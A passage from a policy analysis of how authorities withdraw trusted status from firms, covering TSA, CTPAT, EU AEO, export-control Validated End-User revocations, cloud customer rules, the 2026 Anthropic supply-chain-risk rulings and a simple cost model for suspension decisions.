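TSA's 15-day limit for deciding a petition compares well with *Mallen*. CTPAT's appeal timetable is harder to defend, because a member's suspension can end before its appeal is decided, as the trainer's could in *Barchi*. CBP could reply that members can be reinstated sooner without appealing, as Seko was. CBP might not have to defend the timetable, because the trainer's licence was a protected interest and CTPAT membership may not be.

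### The second chance in section 558(c)

The Administrative Procedure Act gives licence holders a right that does not depend on the Constitution. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before an agency begins formal proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must send the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying.

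Due process gives a firm a chance to argue its case, and section 558(c) also gives it a chance to fix the problem. For example, if inspectors find that a forwarder has trained none of its new staff, TSA would have to tell the forwarder and let it train them before proposing to withdraw its approval. If the forwarder trains them, TSA may no longer have grounds to withdraw the approval.

The right has two exceptions. The first is wilfulness, which would cover a forwarder that knowingly forged its training records. The second applies when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An aviation authority will often be able to invoke the second, but it should have to show that the facts of the case meet it. Unscreened boxes due on tonight's flight clearly qualify, while a certificate filed a month late probably doesn't, even though both concern aviation security.

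TSA's withdrawal rule does not guarantee a firm time to correct the fault. TSA may still satisfy section 558(c) if it has already sent the firm a warning letter or agreed on an action plan with it. A firm that ignored an earlier warning about the same fault would struggle to argue that it had no chance to correct it.

It is less clear whether CTPAT members have this right. The Act defines a licence broadly, to include a "membership" or "other form of permission". A member could rely on the word "membership" and on CBP's description of some other customs privileges as "akin to licenses". CBP could rely on "other form of permission" and reply that importers do not need CTPAT's permission to import. The text supports either reading, but the member has the better case if CBP takes away something the member could not lawfully do without the status, such as using a reserved lane.

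The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a Validated End-User cannot use that section to demand time to correct a fault.

### Evidence the firm cannot see

A firm can do little with a right to reply if it doesn't know the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit has dealt with this mainly by separating classified evidence from the rest. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had cited national security in ordering Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell four American wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the order, but that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence.

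In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the FAA had revoked the American certificates of two Saudi pilots after TSA decided that they posed a security threat, based on classified evidence that the pilots never saw. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the pilots had due-process rights, since they were foreigners living abroad. It held that they had received enough process even if they did have those rights, because they could reply in writing and the judges reviewed the classified evidence themselves.

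A judge's private review of the file is a weak substitute for letting the accused person see it. Suppose an informant reports that a warehouse manager met a smuggler in Miami on 3 May. The manager could prove that he was in hospital that day, but only if he knew what the report said. A judge reading the file without him has no reason to ask whether he was in hospital. The judge can at least check that the informant's report exists and supports the agency's conclusion.

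*Hesai* confirmed that the government must normally disclose the unclassified part before it decides. The Defense Department argued that advance notice might lead companies to hide their ties to China by moving assets or concealing their owners. The court accepted that this risk could justify delaying notice, but the department had to explain why it applied to the specific company. Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list, so it had known for months that the government was interested in it.

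When Hesai won, the court ordered the department to give it a proper chance to respond, but left the designation in place in the meantime because of the security concerns. A trusted firm that won a similar case might also stay suspended while the authority held the hearing it should have held at the start.

### Two rulings on Anthropic

In 2026, two courts considered whether the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, before labelling it a supply-chain risk. The dispute went to two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two statutes. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a security clearance.

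Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the company received notice on 4 March but did not get the determination made under one of the statutes until 19 March.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found a protected interest based on reputation, as in *Hesai*. Anthropic had known that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but the government barred it from federal work without first giving it a chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk.

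A reply from Anthropic could have made a difference. In its only written analysis, the Pentagon warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach its models once they are running on military systems, and the government did not dispute this in court. The Pentagon argued that the company could ask it to reconsider afterwards, but Lin held that the Pentagon had shown no urgency that would justify waiting until then. Secrecy could not explain the delay either, because the government had filed the entire record publicly.

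The case under the other statute went to the D.C. Circuit. That statute normally requires the Pentagon to give notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but lets it delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. On 25 September, the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rejected the company's due-process claim because the Pentagon had notified it promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

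The vote was 2–1. The dissent concerned only what counts as a supply-chain risk, not the hearing, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority cited a need for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments.

The two rulings can partly be reconciled, because they involved different statutes and only the one before the D.C. Circuit contained this exception for urgency. But Congress cannot authorise less process than the Constitution requires, so the exception does not fully explain the result. Much depends on whether the Pentagon had to act before hearing the company. When the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation in April, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation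 Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Until it grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can cite the September ruling to support acting first, as long as it hears the firm soon afterwards.

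### The EU right to be heard

A firm in the EU has a right to be heard before an authority takes a decision that would adversely affect it, without having to prove that its status is liberty or property. Vismara's *The Right to be Heard in EU Customs Law* traces this right to a 1963 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The right binds national authorities whenever they apply EU law, even if no statute mentions a hearing. A Polish aviation authority must therefore normally hear a known consignor before withdrawing its status, although the EU's aviation rules set no time for a reply.

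An importer facing the loss of AEO status has much stronger procedural rights than one facing the loss of CTPAT membership, though both may lose much the same benefits. The AEO rules give the EU importer 30 days to answer, and it would have a right to some hearing even without them.

In customs cases, the authority's letter must also identify the documents on which its grounds are based and tell the firm that it has a right to see them. The authority must consider the firm's reply, and its final reasons must match the ones it gave in advance.

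The time to reply must be adequate, but it need not be long. In *Sopropé* (2008), a case about a Portuguese importer facing a customs bill, the Court of Justice accepted that 8 to 15 days could be enough in principle. TSA's 15 days would therefore not look unusual in Europe.

An authority can restrict the right to be heard for a genuine public interest if the restriction is proportionate and leaves the substance of the right intact. The AEO rules do this for urgent threats and fraud investigations. The EU Court of Justice also treats a stay, which puts a decision on hold, as a partial substitute for an early hearing. In *Kamino* (2014), it held that hearing a firm only after a customs decision could be acceptable if the firm could get a stay in the meantime. American courts also consider what happens to the firm while it waits, but more often they look at how long it waits.

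A court will annul a decision for breach of the right to be heard only if the firm shows that the outcome might have been different had the authority heard it. The companies in *Kamino* could not show this, because they did not dispute how customs had classified their goods. Vismara warns against reading the test too strictly. If a firm had to prove that the decision itself was wrong, the right to be heard would add nothing to an ordinary appeal. Firms can meet the test. The trade article *CJEU on the right to be heard* (2023) reports that the Court recently annulled a Commission regulation over an importer's right to be heard.

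The American approach to such errors is partly similar. In *Hesai*, the government argued that the company had not shown what it would have said at a hearing. The court replied that it could not assume a hearing would have made no difference. But Hesai stayed on the list, whereas a firm that wins in the EU can get the decision annulled. The authority may then be able to make the same decision again after a proper hearing.

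EU law is also more demanding about secret evidence. In *ZZ v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice held that Britain had to tell a man it had refused to admit on security grounds at least the essence of the case against him, even if it could keep the evidence itself secret. Under that rule, the warehouse manager would probably learn that the authority suspected him of dealing with smugglers, but perhaps not the date or place that would let him disprove it.

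### How far courts should defer on security

Security officials often know things that judges do not, such as how smugglers are choosing their routes this month. They also have to act on incomplete evidence, and the public suffers if they wait too long. The D.C. Circuit made a version of this argument in April, when it described Anthropic's side of the balance as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in that case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

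The main argument against deference is that officials get facts wrong, and the firm is often the first to notice. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic was based on the company having a form of access it did not have, and the judge in WuXi's case rejected all three of the government's reasons. These cases show that an agency can make basic mistakes even in a decision it considers important. Two cases can't establish how often security agencies are wrong, especially since companies are more likely to sue when the evidence looks weak.

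Deference also makes it easier for an agency to use security as a pretext. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. A court that accepts every claim of urgency has little chance of distinguishing retaliation from a contract dispute.

It makes sense for judges to defer to TSA more on how dangerous an unscreened box is than on which warehouse it came from. TSA is better placed than a judge to assess the danger, but it has no such advantage in tracing the box, and the warehouse's records might settle that question in an hour. Hearing the firm on such points also helps security, because if TSA closes the wrong warehouse, the one that sent the unscreened box stays open.

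Courts should be more sceptical when an authority claims that it had no time to hear the other side first. The authority can explain what it did between discovering the problem and acting on it without revealing how it screens cargo or who its informants are. If TSA knew about a fault for three weeks before closing a warehouse without notice, it should have to explain why it could not have used two of those days to hear the firm.

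## How fast trust can be withdrawn and what speed costs

TSA saves 15 days if it closes a cargo firm without hearing it first, and an EU customs authority that skips the hearing saves 30. How much those days matter depends on how much time has already gone by. A firm can become unsafe long before anyone stops trusting it, and the delay has five parts:

- *Detection*: the authority learns of the security lapse.
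- *Decision*: officials investigate and choose what to do.
- *Legal notice*: the firm receives the allegations and any time it has to answer them.
- *Spread*: customers, airlines and foreign customs authorities hear that the firm has lost its status.
- *Practical effect*: officers open more of the firm's containers, or airlines refuse its cargo.

News of a suspension sometimes spreads before the notice arrives. A Canadian trucking company that CBP suspended for nine days first heard about it from its customers.

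### Where the time goes

A company can be suspended, and its customers can learn of it, within three days of a drug seizure. On 17 June 2019, a team led by CBP and another federal agency removed 39,525 pounds of cocaine from seven containers on an MSC ship in Philadelphia, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. CBP Seizes MSC Gayane following Cocaine Bust* (2019). CBP suspended MSC from CTPAT the next day, according to *MSC CTPAT Suspended* (2019), a notice from the logistics company Mohawk Global. By 20 June, customers could read MSC's statement in *MSC C-TPAT Certification Suspended for 90 Days by United States CBP* (2019), a bulletin from the customs broker Shapiro.

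Those three days start with the seizure, though, and the cocaine found on another MSC ship in March suggests that smugglers may have been using the line for much longer.

CBP took two years to suspend the air carrier in GAO's audit. It already had a record of the carrier's September 2021 seizure, so nearly all of the delay came from deciding whether to suspend the carrier. Giving the carrier 30 days' notice would have added about 4 percent to the two years.

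CTPAT staff search the seizure database every day, so they quickly detect lapses that lead to a seizure. A lapse that leaves nothing to seize, such as a broken lock on a warehouse door, takes much longer to detect. TSA requires inspectors to visit forwarders at least once a year. If they visit exactly once a year and the lock is equally likely to break on any day, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. The EU's new Customs Code requires a visit to AEOs at least every three years, and at that minimum the average is 18 months.

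A visit may also miss the fault, because the member has time to repair something like a broken lock beforehand. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT)* (2013), CTPAT specialists generally gave members at least 30 days' written notice of a validation review.

No authority appears to publish average times for each stage, but these cases suggest that legal notice rarely causes most of the delay. The longest stage is probably detecting the fault if it is hidden, or deciding whether to act if it is already known. An authority that inspected every six months instead of every year would find hidden faults three months sooner on average, which is about six times as much time as TSA saves by skipping its 15-day notice.

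| Programme | Ordinary track | Urgent track | Appeal time | During the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTPAT | No fixed notice before suspension, then 90 days to answer CBP's letter | Suspension at once | 90 days to file, or 30 over false information; 180 to decide | No stay in the statute |
| EU AEO | 30 days to answer before the decision | Suspension at once, without a hearing | Set by national law | Decision stands unless it looks unlawful or may cause irreparable damage |
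| US customs examination station | Proposed revocation, with written grounds | Suspension at once | 10 calendar days to file, 30 working days to decide | Suspensions stand, most revocations wait |
| US forwarder or cargo screening facility | 15 days to reply, then no deadline for the decision | Withdrawal when the firm receives it | 15 days to petition, 15 to decide | Firm stays closed unless TSA grants a stay |
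| US aircraft repair station | 45 days to explain, 90 to correct | Revocation with no time to correct | 20 days to petition, 15 to decide | No automatic stay |
| EU regulated agent or known consignor | Set by national law and the general right to be heard | Set by national law | Set by national law | Varies by country |

The American authorities and EU customs can all act almost immediately in an emergency. They differ much more in how long an appeal can take.

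A customs authority can avoid postal delays by sending the notice online, and the firm still gets 30 days to reply. The *eAEO-STP User Guide* (2021), a manual for the EU's online trader portal, describes how the authority's plan to suspend a firm appears on the firm's dashboard, with the reasons and a box for the reply.

### How partners find out

CTPAT members can monitor each other's standing in an online system, the Status Verification Interface. Under CBP's *C-TPAT Portal 2.0 Trade User Manual* (2014), a trucker that wanted a customer to monitor its status sent the customer a request, which the customer could accept or decline. Both had to be certified members that had agreed to share their status. If the customer accepted, it saw the trucker listed as "Certified" or "Not Certified".

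To customers, a trucker suspended over a few seals looked the same as one removed for smuggling. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that David Bradley of the Canadian Trucking Alliance complained about this in 2013: "All your customers know is that your C-TPAT privileges have been suspended."

CBP emails connected partners when a member's status changes, according to *CTPAT Business Partner Requirements*, a guide by Veroot, which sells compliance services. This is consistent with what happened when CBP suspended two railways, BNSF and Union Pacific, in August 2023. BNSF said that customers in the programme learned of its new status when CBP issued the suspension, according to Railway Age's *Class I Briefs*. Union Pacific posted its public notice three days later, so customers outside the programme may have learned only from that notice or the press.

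A firm can also leave the system by withdrawing its consent, which removes it from its partners' lists. A trucker that expected a suspension could do this so that its customers never saw "Not Certified", although a careful customer would ask why it was no longer listed.

The larger gap comes while CBP is investigating. A member under review can still appear as "Certified", as CT Strategies explains, so its customers may keep giving freight to a firm CBP already distrusts. Veroot warns that a member using a partner without status may face more inspections. Veroot has a commercial reason to stress that risk, but CTPAT does require members to monitor their partners.

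In EU aviation, the authority must make sure the supply chain database shows a withdrawal within 24 hours. Suppose a regulated agent hands airlines 240 boxes a day. If the authority takes the full 24 hours and nobody phones the airlines, they could accept another 240 boxes as secure after the decision to withdraw the agent's status, and some of those boxes would already be in the air when the database changed.

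EU customs authorities share a database too, but the EU's auditors found that member states did not record suspensions consistently. A customs officer in another member state might therefore still treat a firm as trusted after its home authority has suspended it.

#### News between countries

According to the European Commission, the EU has trusted-trader recognition agreements with Canada, China, Japan, Moldova, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the United Kingdom. They cover firms with AEOS (security and safety) status that consent in writing to having their details shared.

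Suppose CBP finds cocaine in a container from a Dutch manufacturer with this status. Under the decision of the US-EU Joint Customs Cooperation Committee (2012), CBP can stop treating the manufacturer as trusted that day. It must then tell the EU "promptly", but the decision sets no deadline in days. The notice goes by secure email, first to the Commission and then to the member states, according to the EU guidelines in Agencia Tributaria's *Section VI* (2016).

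The Dutch authority would normally have to give the manufacturer 30 days to respond before suspending it. In the meantime the firm would still be trusted in Rotterdam, even though it was an ordinary trader in New York. It would probably stay trusted in Tokyo too, unless Japanese officials heard about the cocaine some other way.

*Decision No 1/2022 of the European Union-Canada Joint Customs Cooperation Committee* (2025) requires both sides to exchange members' status electronically (authorised, suspended, revoked or cancelled), but without the reasons. A Canadian officer who sees "suspended" has to ask for more information to find out whether the firm requested the suspension or is suspected of smuggling.

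When Canada itself withdraws an EU firm's benefits, however, it must give the EU its reasons "within a reasonable time" and may act only on grounds that would justify suspending one of its own members.

### How much suspicion is enough

An authority usually has to decide whether to suspend a firm before it knows if the firm is dangerous. It can make two mistakes, letting a dangerous firm keep its trusted status or suspending an innocent one, and a simple model compares them.

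Let *q* be the chance that the firm is dangerous. Let *h* be the harm that a suspension would prevent each day if it is, and *c* the daily cost of suspending it if it is innocent. Leaving the firm alone then costs *q* × *h* a day on average, while suspending it costs (1 − *q*) × *c*. Suspension is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which is the same as saying:

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

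Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending an innocent screening warehouse costs $200,000 a day and suspending a dangerous one prevents $5 million of harm a day. Suspension then has a lower expected cost than waiting if the probability that the warehouse is dangerous exceeds 0.2 / 5.2, or about 4 percent. If suspension would prevent only $100,000 of harm a day, perhaps because the suspected cargo is counterfeit handbags rather than bombs, that threshold rises to 67 percent.

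A threshold of 4 percent is uncomfortably low. If an authority suspends 100 firms that each have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, about 95 of them will be innocent. Under the model, suspending all 100 is still the better choice, because the other five could do so much harm.

The authority may have a third option, such as letting the warehouse stay open but sending its cargo elsewhere for a second screening. Suppose this partial restriction prevents 80 percent of the harm at 20 percent of the cost of full suspension. In the $5 million case, it is worth imposing once the probability reaches about 1 percent, and full suspension is better only above about 14 percent. The table gives the average daily loss from each choice.

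| Chance that the firm is dangerous | Leave it alone | Partial restriction | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25,000 | $44,800 | $199,000 |
| 5% | $250,000 | $88,000 | $190,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $232,000 | $160,000 |

At 5 percent, an authority that can only suspend the firm or leave it alone should suspend it. If the authority can also impose the partial restriction, choosing suspension instead would more than double the average loss. The restriction also gives the authority time to hear the firm, which is close to the reasoning courts use under the *Mathews* test. In the $100,000 case, the partial restriction becomes worth imposing at about 33 percent and full suspension at about 89 percent.

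#### What a suspension prevents and what it costs

Because *h* covers only the harm that the suspension itself would prevent, it is easy to overestimate. Stagl reports that CTPAT members are five times less likely to face customs examinations. Suppose officers open 1 in 100 of a member's containers, and 5 in 100 after CBP suspends the firm. A smuggler using that firm would get 95 of every 100 containers through instead of 99, so the suspension would prevent only about 4 percent of the harm. CBP could prevent far more of the harm by opening every container the firm sends, which it can do without changing the firm's status.

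Closing a screening warehouse stops all the cargo it would have passed, so *h* is close to the full harm. But *c* is also higher, because the warehouse loses its business, not just faster processing.

Real figures for *c* are scarce. After the MSC suspension, the line's US-inbound volumes fell 5.6 percent in August from a year earlier, against an average of 0.7 percent for all lines, according to *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated* by the trade-data company Panjiva. Its shipments from Central and South America fell 38.6 percent. Panjiva suggests that the suspension contributed to the drop, but some customers may have left because of the cocaine itself, and US authorities had also seized the ship. The drop is therefore better read as an effect of the whole affair than of losing CTPAT status alone.

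### What a slow appeal costs

A slow appeal does not change the threshold for suspending a firm. A suspension that lasts ten times as long prevents ten times the harm if the firm is dangerous and does ten times the damage if it is innocent, so the ratio of harm prevented to damage done stays the same.

But innocent firms lose twelve times as much if they win their appeals after 180 days instead of 15. At $200,000 a day, each firm's loss rises from $3 million to $36 million, and the total for the 95 innocent firms in the earlier example rises from $285 million to about $3.4 billion. Most CTPAT members would lose much less per day than a closed warehouse, but they could wait much longer for an answer.

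An authority that wants to suspend firms on weak suspicion should hear appeals quickly. TSA's deadlines come closer to this than CTPAT's, at least on paper.

Appeals matter more when a firm can't reapply, as in the three years after an EU revocation. *Authorised Economic Operator Criteria*, a handbook from the British tax authority HMRC, provides for revocation over serious customs infringements once the firm has no further right of appeal. This delay protects the firm less if it stays suspended while it appeals.

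Under CBP's rules for one of its electronic filing systems, reproduced by FindLaw, a firm that appeals within ten days can usually keep using the system until CBP decides. CBP withdraws access immediately only if the firm got it through fraud or a false statement of an important fact, or if the firm might seriously harm the system.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The model treats harm and cost as daily amounts, but a firm may lose its best customer on the first day of a suspension and never get it back. Suppose an innocent warehouse loses $2 million this way, on top of $200,000 a day for ten days. The threshold for suspending it rises from about 4 percent to about 7 percent. Reinstating the warehouse quickly would reduce the daily losses but wouldn't bring the customer back, as the Canadian trucker found.

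A bombing is also irreversible, and the harm is much larger. The $5 million a day could represent a 1 in 1,000 daily chance that a dangerous warehouse lets through a bomb that does $5 billion of damage. If officials imagine a $500 billion disaster instead, the threshold for suspension falls to 0.04 percent, or one firm in 2,500. Hardly any authority could be that sure that a firm is safe, so nearly every authority would have to suspend all firms, including the ones that do the screening.

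If the possible damage is that large, the authority needs to add a second check on everybody's cargo rather than suspend individual firms. Once that check is in place, each suspension prevents less harm, so the threshold goes back up.

### Bad estimates of the danger

Officials can also get *q* badly wrong. If 10 of 1,000 firms are dangerous, and an alert flags 9 of those 10 along with 5 percent of the innocent firms, it will flag about 59 firms in total. The chance that a flagged firm is dangerous is then about 15 percent. An official who hears that the alert catches 90 percent of dangerous firms may assume that a flagged firm is 90 percent likely to be dangerous.

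In the $100,000 case, this mistake would lead the official to suspend 50 innocent firms. In the $5 million case it does little damage, because even 15 percent is just enough to justify full suspension. An authority therefore needs to know which side of the threshold the firm is on, but not the precise value of *q*.

CBP has little basis for such an estimate because it rarely carries out the post-incident analyses that would show how often members connected with a seizure turn out to be at fault.

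A hearing is one of the easier ways to improve the estimate of *q*. If a trucking firm sends a photograph of an intact seal, *q* may fall from 15 percent to 1 percent in an afternoon. If the firm can't explain why its driver stopped for two hours near the border, *q* rises. Hearing the firm is worth the delay when its answer could change the decision and the authority can limit the danger in the meantime.

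### Firms that hide their mistakes

A firm's own staff are often the first to notice a lapse. A dispatcher who finds a broken seal can report it to CBP or replace it and say nothing. If a 90-day suspension would cost the trucking company $1 million and CBP has a 1 in 10 chance of discovering the lapse itself, saying nothing would cost the company $100,000 on average. Reporting the seal would cost the full $1 million, ten times as much, if CBP suspends firms that report lapses just as it suspends firms it catches.

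CBP could change this by keeping the penalty for reporting a breach under $100,000, or about nine days' suspension. It could also punish concealment more heavily. If hiding a breach led to removal and $10 million in losses, the average cost of hiding one would rise to $1 million, and the company would gain nothing by doing so.

In 2013 the government promised leniency to members that report their own breaches. According to PCB, members were concerned at the time that customs acted very promptly even when a member had come forward voluntarily. It is hard to tell whether the promise worked. CTPAT's acting director told GAO that, to his knowledge, self-reported incidents "do not occur often". Other officials GAO interviewed had no figures. Members may have few lapses to report, or they may still be afraid to report them.

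Fast suspension can make the whole process slower if it discourages firms from reporting faults. Suppose TSA stopped giving 15 days' notice, and one firm in ten responded by hiding a fault it would otherwise have reported at once. With yearly inspections, each hidden fault would go undetected for six months on average. Averaged over all ten firms, that is a delay of about 18 days each, which is more than the 15 days saved by dropping notice.

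This applies only to firms that want to fix their faults. A firm that smuggles on purpose won't report itself however lenient the authority is, so the authority gives up little against smugglers by promising leniency to honest firms. The promise should still allow partial restrictions. If a warehouse reports that its X-ray machine has been missing things all week, TSA should have the cargo screened elsewhere until the machine works, which it can do without punishing the warehouse for reporting the problem.

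## How access to AI chips and cloud computing is withdrawn today

No verified compute customers exist yet, but the US government already withdraws access to chips and chipmaking tools, and cloud companies cut off customers. Neither has to give the 15 or 30 days' notice that TSA and EU customs authorities normally give.

### Losing Validated End-User status

Under 15 CFR 748.15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which spares approved foreign firms from separate export licences. That section makes VEU status "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part". BIS could therefore remove one plant or one type of machine from a firm's approval and leave the rest in place. The section lists no grounds for any of these actions and gives the firm no notice period or right to reply.

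A committee of officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, sometimes joined by other agencies, decides which firms get trusted status and which lose it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*, the committee must be unanimous to admit a firm but needs only a majority to remove one, which is three votes if only the four named departments vote. A department that disagrees with the result can take it to a higher committee, but the firm can't.

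The firm may not be able to appeal to BIS either, because the bureau's appeal procedure, *Part 756*, does not cover changes to the regulations, and the list of Validated End-Users is part of the regulations. Where the procedure does apply, anyone directly harmed by an administrative action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary can refuse a hearing and must decide only "within a reasonable time". The action remains in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

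BIS could therefore argue that a removed firm cannot appeal. The firm could reply that the committee made a decision about it specifically, and that the form of the announcement should not matter. It is unclear who would win. A firm that BIS suspended by letter would have a better case, because BIS would not have amended any regulation.

Going to court is also difficult. Congress exempted export-control decisions from section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives firms a second chance to comply, and from the Act's ordinary rules on judicial review. The exemption from judicial review leaves a firm mostly with constitutional claims.

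BIS can suspend trusted status quickly. Its 2009 rule *Authorization Validated End-User* suspended Aviza, a maker of chip equipment, and one Indian plant belonging to General Electric. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the suspensions were to last "until further notice". General Electric was then breaking up the joint venture behind the plant, so the plant may have been suspended because of a change of ownership rather than a security lapse.

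### What the data-centre version adds

The 2024 version of the programme for data centres gives BIS more information to base a decision on. As first written, BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required an approved data centre to report every six months on its chips, its customers and how each customer was using the computing power. If a data centre had started renting most of its chips to an unknown company in August, BIS should have learned of it from the report due the following January.

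In January 2025 BIS amended these rules as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The amendments reduced reporting on customers but set out some grounds for revocation. A data centre could lose its status for refusing to cooperate with BIS or for breaking the programme's security and export rules. BIS could revoke the status in one country or worldwide. Some data centres could also lose it if the United States or the host country ended an agreement between the two governments, even if the data centres had done nothing wrong.

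The amendments still gave no time to reply, and they were short-lived. In May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and it stopped enforcing it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. That probably included these grounds for revocation. The general power to suspend or revoke is older and probably survives.

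Revoking a data centre's trusted status is a weak way to stop a dangerous customer. The data centre can no longer receive new chips without a licence, but section 748.15 does not require it to return the chips it has, so a customer already training a model there could carry on.

### The Korean-owned plants in China

The best-known VEU revocation, which affected the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, did not follow a security lapse. Both companies had large plants in China when the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to the country in October 2022. BIS first gave them a waiver and then, in 2023, used VEU status to make the arrangement last. It said at the time that it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

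BIS reversed this policy in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, published on 2 September 2025. It removed three plants from the list. One belonged to Samsung, one to SK Hynix, and the third, in Dalian, was still listed under Intel's name, although SK Hynix had finished buying it earlier that year.

The notice says only that the committee had decided to remove the companies. In a press release, BIS said that they had been sending manufacturing equipment to China without a licence and that this gave them an advantage over US manufacturers, according to Global Sanctions' *US amends EARs for foreign-owned semiconductor fabrication plants in China* (2025). BIS called the programme a loophole. But VEU status allowed companies to ship equipment without a licence, so these companies seem to have lost it for using it as intended.

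A hearing would not have helped the companies much, because BIS had not accused them of any breach. They needed time to apply for licences and bring in spare parts, and BIS gave them some by delaying the revocation for 120 days, until 31 December 2025.

BIS estimated that the change would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 hours of extra work, or about half an hour per application. This includes only the time spent filling in the form, not the weeks or months a plant may wait for an answer, which is the main burden of losing the status.

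The Commerce Department was prepared to license what the companies needed to keep their existing plants running, but not upgrades or expansion, according to Outlook Business. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025 that Washington had approved annual licences for both companies for 2026. These replaced an open-ended status, so the companies would now need to renew their permission each year.

*Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 both companies were spending more on upgrading their Chinese production lines, even though their future access to Western tools was less predictable. (NAND is the type of memory chip used for storage.) The limit on upgrades may have been looser in practice than it first appeared, or the companies may have found equipment that did not need an American licence.

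In November, Washington was withholding approval for American equipment that SK Hynix needed at its Dalian plant, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026). This put pressure on the company's plan to invest $45 billion in New York, which had to meet a year-end tax deadline. *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (TechSpot, 2026), citing Reuters, describes the investment as two memory-chip plants in the town of Marcy. No settlement appears to have been announced by 2 December, when Lee (2026) discussed the dispute in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*.

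While SK Hynix had validated end-user (VEU) status, it could bring approved tools into its Chinese plants without asking permission each time. Now one slow decision can delay a plant in China and complicate an investment in New York, even if nobody has accused the company of anything.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

Validated end-user (VEU) status concerns who may receive chips. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules for companies that rent out computing power, under an executive order from January 2021. The rules would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

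The proposal included two *special measures* that would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts in a particular country or accounts held by a particular foreign person. The Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the country or person was involved in malicious cyber activity using American cloud services. For example, if a foreign reseller kept renting servers to gangs that attacked hospitals, Commerce could have told every American provider to close the reseller's account, or imposed conditions on all customers in the reseller's country.

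Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to consult other departments and consider the damage to legitimate business before choosing a special measure. The measure would have expired after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. This time limit is better than the EU's open-ended suspension of a trader suspected of serious infringements. But the proposal does not appear to have given the customer a chance to answer first. The procedure was still unsettled when BIS asked the public how the Secretary should decide when and how to impose a measure.

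Commerce could have given a provider a trusted status of its own by exempting it from the identity checks if it had an approved programme for detecting and preventing abuse of its services. A provider that was good at spotting stolen payment cards and suspicious traffic, for example, might not have needed to collect every foreign customer's documents. An exempt provider would have had to keep its programme up to date and report on it to Commerce.

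Commerce could also have revoked the exemption, for instance if the provider let its programme lapse. The provider could have stayed in business but would have had to start verifying identities. The change might have affected its customers more, since a foreign start-up that had never submitted ownership documents could suddenly have needed them to keep its account. The proposal does not appear to have given the provider a hearing or a notice period like TSA's 15 days.

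The Commerce Department has not finalized the proposal, which was based on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of them, the Biden administration's order on AI, which was the basis for requiring reports when foreign customers trained large AI models. The other order, which Trump issued in 2021 during his first term, covers the identity checks and special measures and remains in effect.

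### Cutting off customers through the 2026 chip rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes a data centre's supply of advanced chips depend on how much computing it sells to companies based in China and certain other countries. The licensing threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

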